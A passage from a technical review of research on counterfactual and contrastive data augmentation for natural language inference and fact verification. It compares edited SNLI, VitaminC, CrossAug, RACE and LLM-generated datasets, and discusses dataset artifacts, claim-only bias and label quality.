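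They also checked whether a model could recognise edited text and treat it differently. When BERT was trained to tell original SNLI pairs from edited ones, it scored within about three points of the majority baseline, so this is unlikely to explain the gains. The results show that BERT made more use of the premise. But the edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the edited training pairs, so a different test was needed to find out whether BERT had become better at inference on other text.

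### The same number of ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test on MNLI, which covers more kinds of text than SNLI. They compared three training sets: the 8,300 original and edited examples, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the ordinary examples five times to avoid relying on a single sample. In each round, they trained RoBERTa-base 20 times with different training settings and random seeds, and they compared median accuracies on MNLI's 20,000 validation examples.

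Models trained on the edited data did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than models trained on an ordinary sample of equal size. Adding ordinary examples would therefore have helped as much as adding edited ones. One explanation is that the edited set was less varied than the ordinary sample. The originals contained 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the ordinary sample 60,200. Because editors change as little as possible, each edited example mostly repeats text already in the training data.

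Joshi and He later ran a similar comparison. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on the edited data and 73.8% after training on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI. BERT scored 60.2% and 59.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Joshi and He suggest that ordinary examples were already enough for RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, to learn most of what the edits were meant to teach.

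In their experiments, edited data gave higher MNLI accuracy than ordinary data when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger sets, ordinary data matched and then exceeded that accuracy. This fits Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300 examples and suggests that edits are most useful when labelled data are scarce.

Huang and colleagues also used two collections of challenge examples, covering skills such as numerical reasoning, antonyms and logic. Edited and ordinary data mostly gave similar results, with one clear exception. A negation test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but tempts a model that associates negation with contradiction. Here the model trained on edits did worse than the one trained on ordinary examples, and worse even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Adding 6,664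 checked examples had made the model less robust. (All of the models scored below 3% on examples from HANS, so that set could not separate them.)

### Models learn the features that editors change

People seem able to identify words that matter beyond one dataset, so the editors' choice of words does not seem to be the problem. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested whether the words that people consider decisive matter to a model. They took SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justify the label, and replaced either those words or the rest with random ones before training BERT. With only entailment and contradiction as labels, replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy on matched MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing the other words lowered it to 70.8%.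 The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the selected pairs had at least ten highlighted words and often few others.

A minimal edit changes only a few of the words that matter, and Joshi and He's linear model predicts that a classifier trained on such edits will neglect the rest. To test this prediction on the human-edited SNLI data, they used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six types. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of that type, then tested it on all six types. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over five runs.

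| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

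Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it by 7 on word replacements and 14 on negation. Training on word replacements also raised accuracy on its own type and lowered it on every other. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the changes in the other types. Some scores varied by four or five points between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the losses from training on insertions are too large to dismiss.

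Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. This is the most direct evidence that the diversity of edits matters in its own right. It also helps explain why larger edited sets brought so little improvement, because additional edits add little new information if workers keep making the same few kinds of change. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, adding more edits worsened results on a related dataset, which Joshi and He attribute to overfitting to the edit types.

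Editors who repeat the same habits can also strengthen the correlations that their edits were supposed to break. Among SNLI hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label, and Joshi and He found that its share was even higher in the edited data. The editors' word choices may explain the increase, since Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that "no" was among the ten words workers most often inserted to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Such edits violate the independence assumption behind Gardner and colleagues' proposition.

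The extra correlation affected the trained models. Models trained on edited data scored 49.6% on the test that appends "and false is not true", compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. Accuracy varied by up to five points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but Huang and colleagues had also found a loss on the same negation test.

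Among pairs whose premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words, the edited data also had a higher share of entailments than the original data. Minimal edits produce many pairs with high overlap, and apparently too few of these were neutral or contradictory. Models trained on the edited data and models trained on ordinary data both scored below 10% on the HANS examples where high overlap does not mean entailment, so the test cannot show whether the extra skew toward entailment did further harm.

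### Contrastive evidence from Wikipedia

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, obtained much better results in fact verification with VitaminC, a dataset that uses existing edits to Wikipedia, where editors constantly correct and update articles. When a revision changes a fact, the old and new sentences form nearly identical pieces of evidence that contradict each other.

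The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to select sentences whose facts had probably changed. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and confirmed a factual change in 107,056. Seventy English speakers then wrote claims about the confirmed revisions. Where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another that the new sentence supported and the old one refuted. For example, an article on spaying first said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and later called this a superstition. The old sentence supports "Spayed animals gain weight" and the new one refutes it. If a revision only added or removed information, one of the two sentences might not say enough to judge the claim.

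The real revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs are synthetic, meaning that annotators invented the revisions, expanding FEVER examples in the same way as Symmetric FEVER. The synthetic pairs broaden the subject matter. In samples of 100 claims, about half of those from real revisions concerned quantities, while most of the synthetic ones concerned facts about particular people or things.

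Label quality was similar to that of earlier datasets. Three more annotators labelled 2,000 pairs, and their agreement with the original labels and each other, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SNLI and 0.68 for FEVER. The claims alone were almost no help in predicting the labels. Every synthetic claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and a claim-only classifier trained on the real pairs scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported".

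Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT models on FEVER or MNLI, on VitaminC, and on combinations of these datasets. The table gives test accuracy (%) for the larger model, ALBERT-xlarge. The "usual training set" is FEVER for the first three tests and MNLI for the other two.

| Test set | Usual training set | Usual set plus VitaminC | VitaminC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 96.1 | 76.0 |
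| Symmetric FEVER | 87.1 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Adversarial FEVER | 72.6 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 88.9 | 89.0 | 79 |
| Adversarial NLI | 36.4 | 40.1 | 42.7 |

Adding VitaminC to the training data barely changed accuracy on the ordinary test sets but raised it by about 8 points on both FEVER challenge sets, Adversarial FEVER and Symmetric FEVER. The gain on Adversarial FEVER is stronger evidence, because contestants wrote its claims to defeat existing systems, whereas VitaminC's synthetic pairs follow the same procedure as Symmetric FEVER. Models also became more sensitive to evidence. When the researchers replaced the evidence for a FEVER claim with contrasting evidence, the model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 65% of cases, compared with 91% for the model also trained on VitaminC.

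Schuster and colleagues report a 6-point gain on Adversarial NLI, for which crowd workers wrote examples that fooled existing models. That figure compares training on MNLI alone with training on VitaminC alone, and combining the two gives a gain of 4 points. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so even the best model remained close to chance. Still, data written for fact verification improved an NLI model on examples unlike its own training set, which the human-edited SNLI data had not done.

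VitaminC is large, so Schuster and colleagues also tested whether its size explained the gains. They built training sets, each with 100,000 supported and refuted pairs, that mixed FEVER and VitaminC in different proportions. Accuracy on both challenge sets rose with VitaminC's share. Adding MNLI instead of VitaminC to FEVER had little effect on Adversarial FEVER and lowered the larger model's score by 2.6 points. So much of VitaminC's benefit must come from its content.

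### Why edits helped in some experiments and not in others

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The positive results for edited SNLI come from tests on which a hypothesis shortcut fails, while MNLI contains artifacts similar to SNLI's. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of overlap in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. They had annotators write hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences by the MNLI procedure, then trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the data. It scored 52.2% on MNLI, although its training data came from different annotators and source text. A model that stops relying on such artifacts loses some accuracy on MNLI, even if it has become better at inference.

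Results from sentiment analysis support this explanation. In film reviews, "horror" correlates with negative opinions and "romance" with positive ones, but these associations are of little use for judging kitchen appliances. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and human-edited film reviews with BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary ones, using test sets where such associations no longer work well. The model trained on edited data was more accurate on Amazon reviews (83.3% against 80.0%), Yelp reviews (86.6% against 84.3%) and Twitter posts (82.8% against 72.6%).

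The choice of test cannot explain the results on negation, however, because that test penalises the shortcut and training on edited data still made the model worse. A better explanation is which of the two texts people edited. If the hypothesis stays fixed while the premise changes, every word in the hypothesis occurs with several labels. But people who rewrite the hypothesis to fit a requested label can fall back into the habits that created the artifacts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's data include both kinds of edit. VitaminC pairs each claim with contrasting evidence, so the claim's wording alone is of little use for predicting the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) follows the same principle, using a language model to edit the premise and requiring it to leave the hypothesis unchanged.

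Having annotators edit text can reduce artifacts, but this does not necessarily make a model better. Bowman and colleagues had annotators write hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise. The accuracy of a model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 57.9% with the standard procedure to 40.4%, and the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. But a model trained on both the premises and hypotheses of these 8,500 examples scored 79.8% on MNLI, against 81.5% with the standard procedure. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on the NLI data first and then on eight other language tasks, its average score was 69.6 with the edited hypotheses and 72.2 with the ordinary ones. They suggest that free writing produces more creative examples, and that this makes some artifacts tolerable when the data are used for pretraining.

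Diversity probably accounts for another part of the difference between VitaminC and the edited SNLI data. VitaminC draws on more than 100,000 revisions that Wikipedia's editors made for their own reasons, while the edited SNLI set starts from 1,666 captions, and its annotators were asked to make the smallest edits that would change the label. In sentiment analysis, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that automatic rewrites with larger, looser changes beat minimal human edits in some settings, even though the human edits presumably had cleaner labels. But nobody has separated the causes in VitaminC. Its examples differ from FEVER's in subject matter, in how annotators wrote the claims and in the contrast between pieces of evidence, and the 100,000-pair experiment changed all of these together.

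The time it takes to write minimal edits weakens the case for commissioning them as training data. Workers in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's pilot took about four minutes per revised sentence. Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three new hypotheses in three to four minutes, and giving them text to edit saved no time. The workers and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but edits would need to be considerably more useful than ordinary examples to justify the extra time. VitaminC avoided some of this work by using existing revisions, though people still had to check them and write the claims.

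These experiments used models from 2018 to 2020, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the size-matched NLI comparison. Researchers still train on the edited SNLI data. *PairCFR* (2024), for example, adds contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples. Others use human edits mainly for testing, as Huang and colleagues recommended. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), language models write the edited training examples in several languages, and the test set consists of human-edited examples with balanced labels.

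## Training experiments with automatic contrastive pairs for fact verification

Building VitaminC still required people to check revisions and write claims. In 2021, Lee and colleagues built CrossAug, a program that edits claims and evidence automatically and so could add contrastive pairs to any fact-verification dataset for little more than the cost of computing. It alters a claim and its evidence, then combines the original and altered texts into pairs. It also assigns the labels, which are correct only if the edits work as intended.

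### How CrossAug makes its examples

CrossAug starts with FEVER claims that are labeled as supported and rest on a single piece of evidence. Its first stage generates a false version of each claim. To do this, Lee and colleagues trained BART, a language model that converts one text into another, on WikiFactCheck-English, a dataset that pairs true claims with false versions written by annotators. The annotators had to keep the subject and approximate length, so many false versions differ from the true ones by only a few words, and BART learned to make similarly small changes.

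BART changes the supported claim "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days" to "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed less than 10 days". According to the evidence, filming took place over 30 days in Arizona, so the evidence refutes the new claim.

The second stage is a plain text search. The program compares the two claims, finds that "less than 10 days" has replaced "over 30 days", searches the evidence for the exact words "over 30 days" and makes the same replacement there. The search often succeeds because the words BART changes tend to state the fact the claim took from the evidence. The new evidence is slightly ungrammatical ("took place less than 10 days in Arizona") and untrue of the real film. That doesn't matter for the task, since a model should judge a claim by the evidence it receives.

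Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives four labelled examples:

| Filming time in the claim | Filming time in the evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 30 days | over 30 days | supported | FEVER |
| less than 10 days | over 30 days | refuted | first stage |
| over 30 days | less than 10 days | refuted | second stage |
| less than 10 days | less than 10 days | supported | second stage |

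This is the arrangement of Symmetric FEVER, in which each claim and each piece of evidence occurs once with each label.

Many claims do not yield all four examples. CrossAug skips a claim if BART returns it unchanged. If more than three words change, CrossAug pairs the new claim with the original evidence and labels the pair refuted, but it does not edit the evidence, because longer replacements often turn the evidence into nonsense. It also excludes refuted and not-enough-information claims from the start. As a result, it adds an average of 0.58 new examples for every original one.

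The sample outputs that Lee and colleagues published with their code include varied edits. BART changes "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" to "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers", which removes a negation. It changes "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England" to "Claire Danes is married to an actor from France", where only the change of country affects the meaning. Labels can be wrong if BART merely rewords a claim, or if the words that the program replaces in the evidence refer to something else there. Lee and colleagues reported no human check of the labels, so the error rate on FEVER is unknown.

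### Results on four test sets

Lee and colleagues trained BERT-base on FEVER with each method, using five random seeds, and tested it on ordinary FEVER and three harder sets. They compared CrossAug with two common augmentation methods that keep the label. Easy data augmentation (EDA) makes small random changes to a claim, such as swapping words or substituting synonyms. Paraphrasing uses GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to reword the claim. Both add one new example for every original. They also compared CrossAug with example re-weighting and product of experts (PoE). The table gives mean accuracy (%); the last two rows use only part of CrossAug.

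| Training method | FEVER development set | Symmetric FEVER | Adversarial FEVER | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 86.15 | 58.77 | 49.66 | 40.81 |
| EDA | 85.09 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 41.21 |
| Paraphrasing | 84.33 | 59.02 | 52.53 | 40.60 |
| Re-weighting | 85.56 | 61.87 | 49.92 | 43.80 |
| PoE | 86.50 | 65.30 | 51.07 | 46.69 |
| CrossAug | 85.34 | 68.90 | 51.78 | 44.17 |
| New claims only | 85.70 | 61.00 | 51.96 | 43.06 |
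| Changed evidence only | 85.87 | 67.06 | 51.46 | 43.70 |

CrossAug raised accuracy on Symmetric FEVER by 10.1 points but lowered it on ordinary FEVER by 0.8. EDA and paraphrasing added more examples than CrossAug but left the Symmetric score almost unchanged, so the size of the training set does not explain the gain.

However, the choice of test set favours CrossAug. CrossAug's training examples have the same four-way structure as Symmetric FEVER, whereas PoE's do not. Clark and colleagues' warning about training on examples that resemble the test applies here too. The edits are also similar. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines 316 claims from Symmetric FEVER and finds explicit negation in only 22. Most pairs there differ by a substituted noun or date, the kind of edit that CrossAug's search-and-replace step handles best.

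Lee and colleagues report that CrossAug had the largest average gain over all four test sets, but it beat PoE by only 3.70 points to 3.54, and that lead comes entirely from Symmetric FEVER. On the other three sets, PoE gained 2.5 points on average and CrossAug 1.6. The size of CrossAug's lead on Symmetric FEVER may also depend on training details, since PoE gained 6.5 points there in this experiment, while *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* had reported a gain of 9.8.

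The methods scored similarly on Adversarial FEVER. Paraphrasing scored highest, but the gaps between it, CrossAug and PoE are about as large as the variation between runs.

PoE leads clearly on Fool Me Twice, but every score there is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. This is probably because the models learned three labels from FEVER, and "not enough information" is never correct on this set. CrossAug adds only supported and refuted examples, so some of its gain may come from choosing the third label less often.

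These 2021 results are for a small model and predate competing methods such as CLEVER, which leaves the training data unchanged and corrects for the claim's influence at test time.

### Training with 1% of the data

Lee and colleagues also drew small samples of 0.1% to 1% of the FEVER training set, with equal numbers of each label. They drew five samples of each size and trained five models on each sample. CrossAug outperformed the unaugmented model on all four test sets. With 1% of the data, or 2,427 original examples, it did better on Symmetric FEVER than BERT trained on the full dataset without augmentation.

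That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model trained on all of FEVER scored only 58.77% on Symmetric FEVER after learning the shortcut, and more data of the same kind would not have helped it much. CrossAug also uses human-written data that the other methods lack, since BART was trained on WikiFactCheck-English to falsify claims. A project with 2,427 labelled claims in a specialised field would still need a generator that works on that field's text.

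PoE gave little or no improvement with these small training samples, except on Fool Me Twice, and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. It has to learn the bias from the training data before it can correct for it, and a few hundred claims may not be enough. EDA and paraphrasing gave moderate gains, although they had almost no effect on the Symmetric test with the full dataset. When examples are very scarce, some of the benefit of augmentation comes from having more of them.

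### Why a claim needs both labels

The last two rows of CrossAug's results table show the effect of each stage alone. Adding only the new claims with their original evidence raised the Symmetric score by 2.2 points, to 61.00%. Adding only the original claims with changed evidence raised it by 8.3 points, to 67.06%, which is most of the full method's gain. The program changes evidence only after BART has produced a new claim, so the larger gain cannot be due to a larger set of added examples.

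The two cases differ in what a model could learn from the claim alone. In the first, "filmed over 30 days" is always supported and "filmed less than 10 days" is always refuted, so a model can fit both examples without using the evidence. In the second, "filmed over 30 days" is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by another, so a model needs the evidence to tell the two examples apart. Editing the premise has the same advantage in NLI.

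The first stage alone could even strengthen an artifact. Suppose FEVER contained 1,000 claims with "did not", of which 83% were refuted, the share that Schuster and colleagues found. If a generator added 200 such claims, all labeled only "refuted", the share would rise to 86%. If each new claim also appeared with changed evidence that supported it, the share would fall to 74%.

CrossAug's design gives some reason for concern, although this is an inference that Lee and colleagues did not test. When BART inserts "not" into a claim, the original claim contains no replaced word for the program to look for in the evidence. Negated claims may therefore be among those most likely to remain with only the label "refuted". Counting phrases and labels in the augmented data, as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER, would show whether this happens.

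The first stage slightly improved the Symmetric score in the experiment, possibly because many of its refuted claims contain no negation, like the one about an actor from France. FEVER has few refuted claims, and these additions give a model more examples of ordinarily worded claims that the evidence contradicts.

Lee and colleagues did not train a claim-only classifier on the augmented data either. The result on Symmetric FEVER shows that BERT relied less on the claim, but it does not measure how much of the original artifact remained in the training set.

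### When the evidence comes from several documents

CrossAug looks for a claim's words in one piece of evidence, but many claims need more than one. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that the 1997 Rookie of the Year in the CART racing series drives a Ford Fusion in NASCAR races. One passage names Patrick Carpentier as a driver of the car, and another names him as the 1997 rookie. The name that joins the two passages does not occur in the claim, so comparing two versions of the claim can't reveal it.

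Their method, RACE, begins with the evidence instead:

1. A trained model picks out the sentences and words in the evidence that determine the label.
2. For supported claims, a program changes names, dates, places or numbers among those words. It makes the same change in every passage, so that the passages still connect. A RoBERTa classifier must then judge that the edited evidence refutes the original claim, or the program discards the edit.
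3. T5, another text-to-text model, writes ten new claims from the evidence. Each must mention at least one of the important names or figures from every passage. For supported examples T5 works from the edited evidence, and for refuted ones from the original.
4. The same classifier rejects new claims whose label, judged against the original evidence, has not changed. Of the remainder, the program keeps the one most similar to the original claim.

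Zhu and colleagues applied RACE and several other methods to HoVer, a dataset whose claims need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. They trained RoBERTa-base on the resulting data and tested it on nine datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) on four of these datasets and the mean over all nine.

| Source of added data | HoVer | FEVER | Fool Me Twice | VitaminC | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
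| None | 82.6 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 67.1 | 64.1 |
| CrossAug | 82.3 | 65.9 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 80.1 | 77.8 | 50.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| RACE with T5-large | 83.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 64.9 |

CrossAug's data made the model substantially worse on FEVER, the dataset Lee and colleagues had designed the method for. But the comparison used only part of CrossAug, because the older methods could not produce usable changed evidence for HoVer. Zhu and colleagues therefore mainly compared new claims paired with the original evidence. For CrossAug, this meant adding about 11,000 claims, all labelled refuted, without the pairs that had produced most of its improvement on FEVER.

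Many of those labels were probably wrong as well. A RoBERTa classifier trained on HoVer agreed with the new label for only 31% of CrossAug's claims, compared with 42% of ChatGPT's and 94% of RACE's. RACE's figure is inflated because a classifier of the same kind had already removed the examples it disagreed with. Before that filtering, agreement was 84%. The classifier also makes mistakes, so none of these figures gives a true error rate, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 31% and 84%.

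RACE avoided the damage but raised the mean by less than a point. On Fool Me Twice and VitaminC, the two sets designed to defeat claim-only shortcuts, scores changed by less than a point in either direction. Adding 3,511 pairs of original claims and changed evidence did not help on those two sets. This differs from CrossAug's ablation, possibly because there were few such pairs or because VitaminC and Fool Me Twice do not share the pairs' structure.

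Zhu and colleagues reported no claim-only test, but one of their examples suggests a reason to run one. RACE used evidence about the film *Four Weddings and a Funeral* to produce a claim that the songwriter Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman, who is an actress in the film. RACE generates new refuted claims from evidence with scrambled names and dates, and new supported claims from real evidence. A model could therefore learn to reject claims that sound implausible without using the evidence. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (Lu and Liu, 2024) later reused RACE to train the larger Llama 2 7B, using the edited words as hints for written explanations.

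### When the evidence is insufficient

CrossAug's new examples are all either supported or refuted, so they don't teach a model when to answer "not enough information". Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) addressed this label in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* by deleting parts of the evidence. For example, evidence that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 1935 refutes the claim that he discovered it in 2005. Without the words "in 1935", the evidence is no longer enough to verify or refute the claim.

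Atanasova and colleagues' program removes either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause, and keeps the remaining text grammatical. To find which deletions matter, they used three classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and compared the classifiers' answers with human judgements of 3,000 shortened examples.

When all three classifiers judged the remaining evidence insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three judged it sufficient, people disagreed in 430 of 1,000. The classifiers' unanimous judgments were therefore reliable for insufficient evidence but not for sufficient evidence. The models were best at detecting deleted dates (63% accuracy) and worst at detecting deleted adverbs (21%).

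The augmentation relies on the first, dependable kind of agreement. For each claim in the training set, it can add three examples:

- the claim with shortened evidence, labelled "not enough information", if the two classifiers not being trained both choose that label;
- the claim with its full evidence plus an irrelevant sentence from the same article, with the original label;
- the claim with only the irrelevant sentence, labelled "not enough information".

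The irrelevant sentence is the one that shares the most words with the claim, which discourages a model from treating shared words as support. As in CrossAug's second stage, the same claim appears with different evidence and different labels, and the new examples need no manual labeling.

Atanasova and colleagues trained models on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC and tested them on the human-judged examples. They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the scores for each label and weights all labels equally. BERT's score rose from 59.5 to 67.2 on the FEVER examples, from 58.2 to 75.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 72.9 on VitaminC. Scores on the ordinary test sets also rose, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The researchers also tested the models after replacing each claim's evidence with the most similar-looking evidence from another claim. RoBERTa correctly classified this evidence as insufficient in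 95% of FEVER cases, up from 82%.

They also measured claim-only bias by giving the trained models a claim and no evidence. On the HoVer examples, BERT still judged 36% of the claims supported, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%, but each figure fell below 1% after augmentation. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict without evidence in fewer than 4% of cases even before augmentation.

A model can have a near-zero rate on this test and still use the shortcut. The rate for FEVER was low from the start, even though Schuster and colleagues had shown that FEVER's claims alone reveal much about their labels. A model can learn to answer "not enough information" whenever evidence is obviously missing and still rely on the claim's wording when some evidence is present. Symmetric FEVER always supplies evidence, so the test on it would detect this reliance on wording.

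### Training data written by large language models

Since 2024, most new training sets for fact verification have come from prompted language models, which can write whole claims and documents. Unlike earlier sets, these are usually meant to train a small model to check the output of larger ones, and their developers judge them mostly by overall accuracy.

*MiniCheck* (2024) kept the principle that a claim should appear with both labels. In one of its two procedures, GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document from all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other documents that each leave out one sentence and usually do not support it. The second procedure starts with real documents, uses GPT-4 to summarise parts of them, and then deletes sentences from the source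 text.

Trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from Adversarial NLI, the Flan-T5 model (770 million parameters) reached 74.7% on a collection of ten fact-checking datasets, compared with 59.9% without the synthetic examples. GPT-4 scored 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost. Models trained on simpler synthetic data, made by asking GPT-4 directly for supporting and non-supporting documents or by having it insert errors into summaries, did not learn to combine facts across sentences.

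These gains came despite many doubtful labels. Three of the researchers judged 80 examples and found 80% of the labels correct for the first procedure and 78% for the second. Some disputed cases were matters of interpretation, and individual annotators matched the agreed labels only 85% and 88% of the time. *MiniCheck* reports accuracy on the benchmark but no claim-only test. Its design should limit claim-only bias, because many claims appear with several documents, but nobody has verified this.

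Later work mainly looked for harder examples. *FactCG* (2025) measures how many linked facts MiniCheck's claims require and builds claims from graphs of such links. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) combines 57,000 examples from Adversarial NLI with 25,200 synthetic examples that need several reasoning steps. It reports better overall performance, with large gains on HoVer and another multi-step test.

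*SYNTHVERIFY* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2025) generates both evidence and claims, so it needs no source documents. GPT-4o-mini proposes a subject area, plans and writes a passage, and writes a claim that the passage supports. It then turns that claim into a refuted one by changing a name, date, relationship or property, and into a not-enough-information one by making it vaguer. Fine-tuning on this data raised the average score over eight datasets, with each label weighted equally, from 49.6% to 62.8% for InternLM2.5-7B and from 39.8% to 59.9% for Llama-3-8B. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored exactly at chance on several datasets, which suggests that it was giving the same answer every time. Some of its 20-point gain may therefore come from learning to use all the labels.

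Three annotators checked 50 of the examples, and the assigned labels matched the majority judgement 79.6% of the time, close to MiniCheck's rate. The procedure for not-enough-information claims probably accounts for some of the errors. In Zhao and Flanigan's example, the procedure changes "shows a 70% reduction in hospitalization rates" to "suggests a significant reduction", but evidence of a 70% reduction surely supports the vaguer claim.

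The procedure may also create a new artifact. All three claims share the same evidence, so only their wording differs between labels. If words such as "suggests" and "significant" occur mostly in not-enough-information claims, a model can learn to associate them with that label, just as earlier models learned to rely on "did not". Zhao and Flanigan reported only accuracy, so this remains an inference from the prompts. InternLM's accuracy on VitaminC rose from 33.3% to 58.7%, which a claim-only shortcut could not easily produce, but a model can use both the evidence and a shortcut.

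Labels became more reliable with stronger generators and simpler requests. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise long documents, write true claims from the summaries and then add unsupported details or contradictions. Annotators checked 540 claims and confirmed 97% to 99% of the labels, depending on the type. Training on both contradictions and unsupported details worked better than training on unsupported details alone, but the accuracy gains were modest and inconsistent.

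The data with cleaner labels was not tested for claim-only bias, and the design again keeps the document fixed while the claim changes. *InFi-Check* (2026) does the same on a larger scale, with one correct claim per document and nine altered claims that each contain a different type of error. Pairing the altered claims with altered documents, as CrossAug does, would remove this weakness but require reliable edits to much longer texts.

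*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis, reports one claim-only test of generated data, using an earlier system in which BART writes scientific claims and a second program negates them. Classifiers trained on these claims without evidence scored close to chance on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, while classifiers trained on SciFact's own claims, which people had negated by hand, scored well above chance. The generated claims evidently did not reproduce SciFact's artifacts. But because the test claims came from SciFact, the experiment could have missed artifacts peculiar to the generator, and the thesis acknowledges that differences between the two sets of claims may have contributed to the low score.

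For some narrow edits, such as unit conversions, rules can guarantee that the label is correct. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested models that compare quantities in a scientific sentence and its summary. A fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, recognised only 36.5% of correct summaries after a program converted their units, for example from 95 °C to 368.15 K. Adding converted examples to the training data raised this to 98.2%. Macro F1 on an outside dataset rose less, from 0.791 to 0.828, but this is better evidence of wider benefit because the first test used the same conversion rules as the training data.

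Zhang's edits keep the label and target one known weakness, and the experiments did not measure claim-only bias. The small augmented ModernBERT also trailed large models on Zhang's main benchmark, scoring 0.902, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.951 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.973 without task-specific training.

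## Training experiments with whole generated examples: G-DAug and the effect of wrong labels

Whereas CrossAug and human editors change part of an existing example, Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) had a language model write entire examples in *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*. They designed their method, G-DAug, for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge in settings with little training data, and tested it on NLI only as a side experiment. The paper is relevant to debiasing mainly for its experiments on wrong labels.

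### How G-DAug writes and selects examples

One of the datasets, CommonsenseQA, contains questions such as where a person can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. To produce more questions like this, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately to write new questions based on the training questions, correct answers to a given question, and wrong answers, called distractors. Every new question comes with a label, because the option written by the correct-answer generator is marked as correct.

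That label is wrong if the answer generator makes a mistake or a distractor happens to be correct. G-DAug can therefore relabel the generated examples with the answers chosen by a RoBERTa classifier trained on the human examples. Yang and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide whether to relabel for CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill, and relabelled by default for the other datasets.

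Next, a filter removes examples that would probably do harm. An example counts as harmful if adding it to the training set would raise the model's loss on validation data. Retraining the model for every candidate would cost far too much, so the filter estimates the change with an *influence function*:

L_val(with x) − L_val(without x) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

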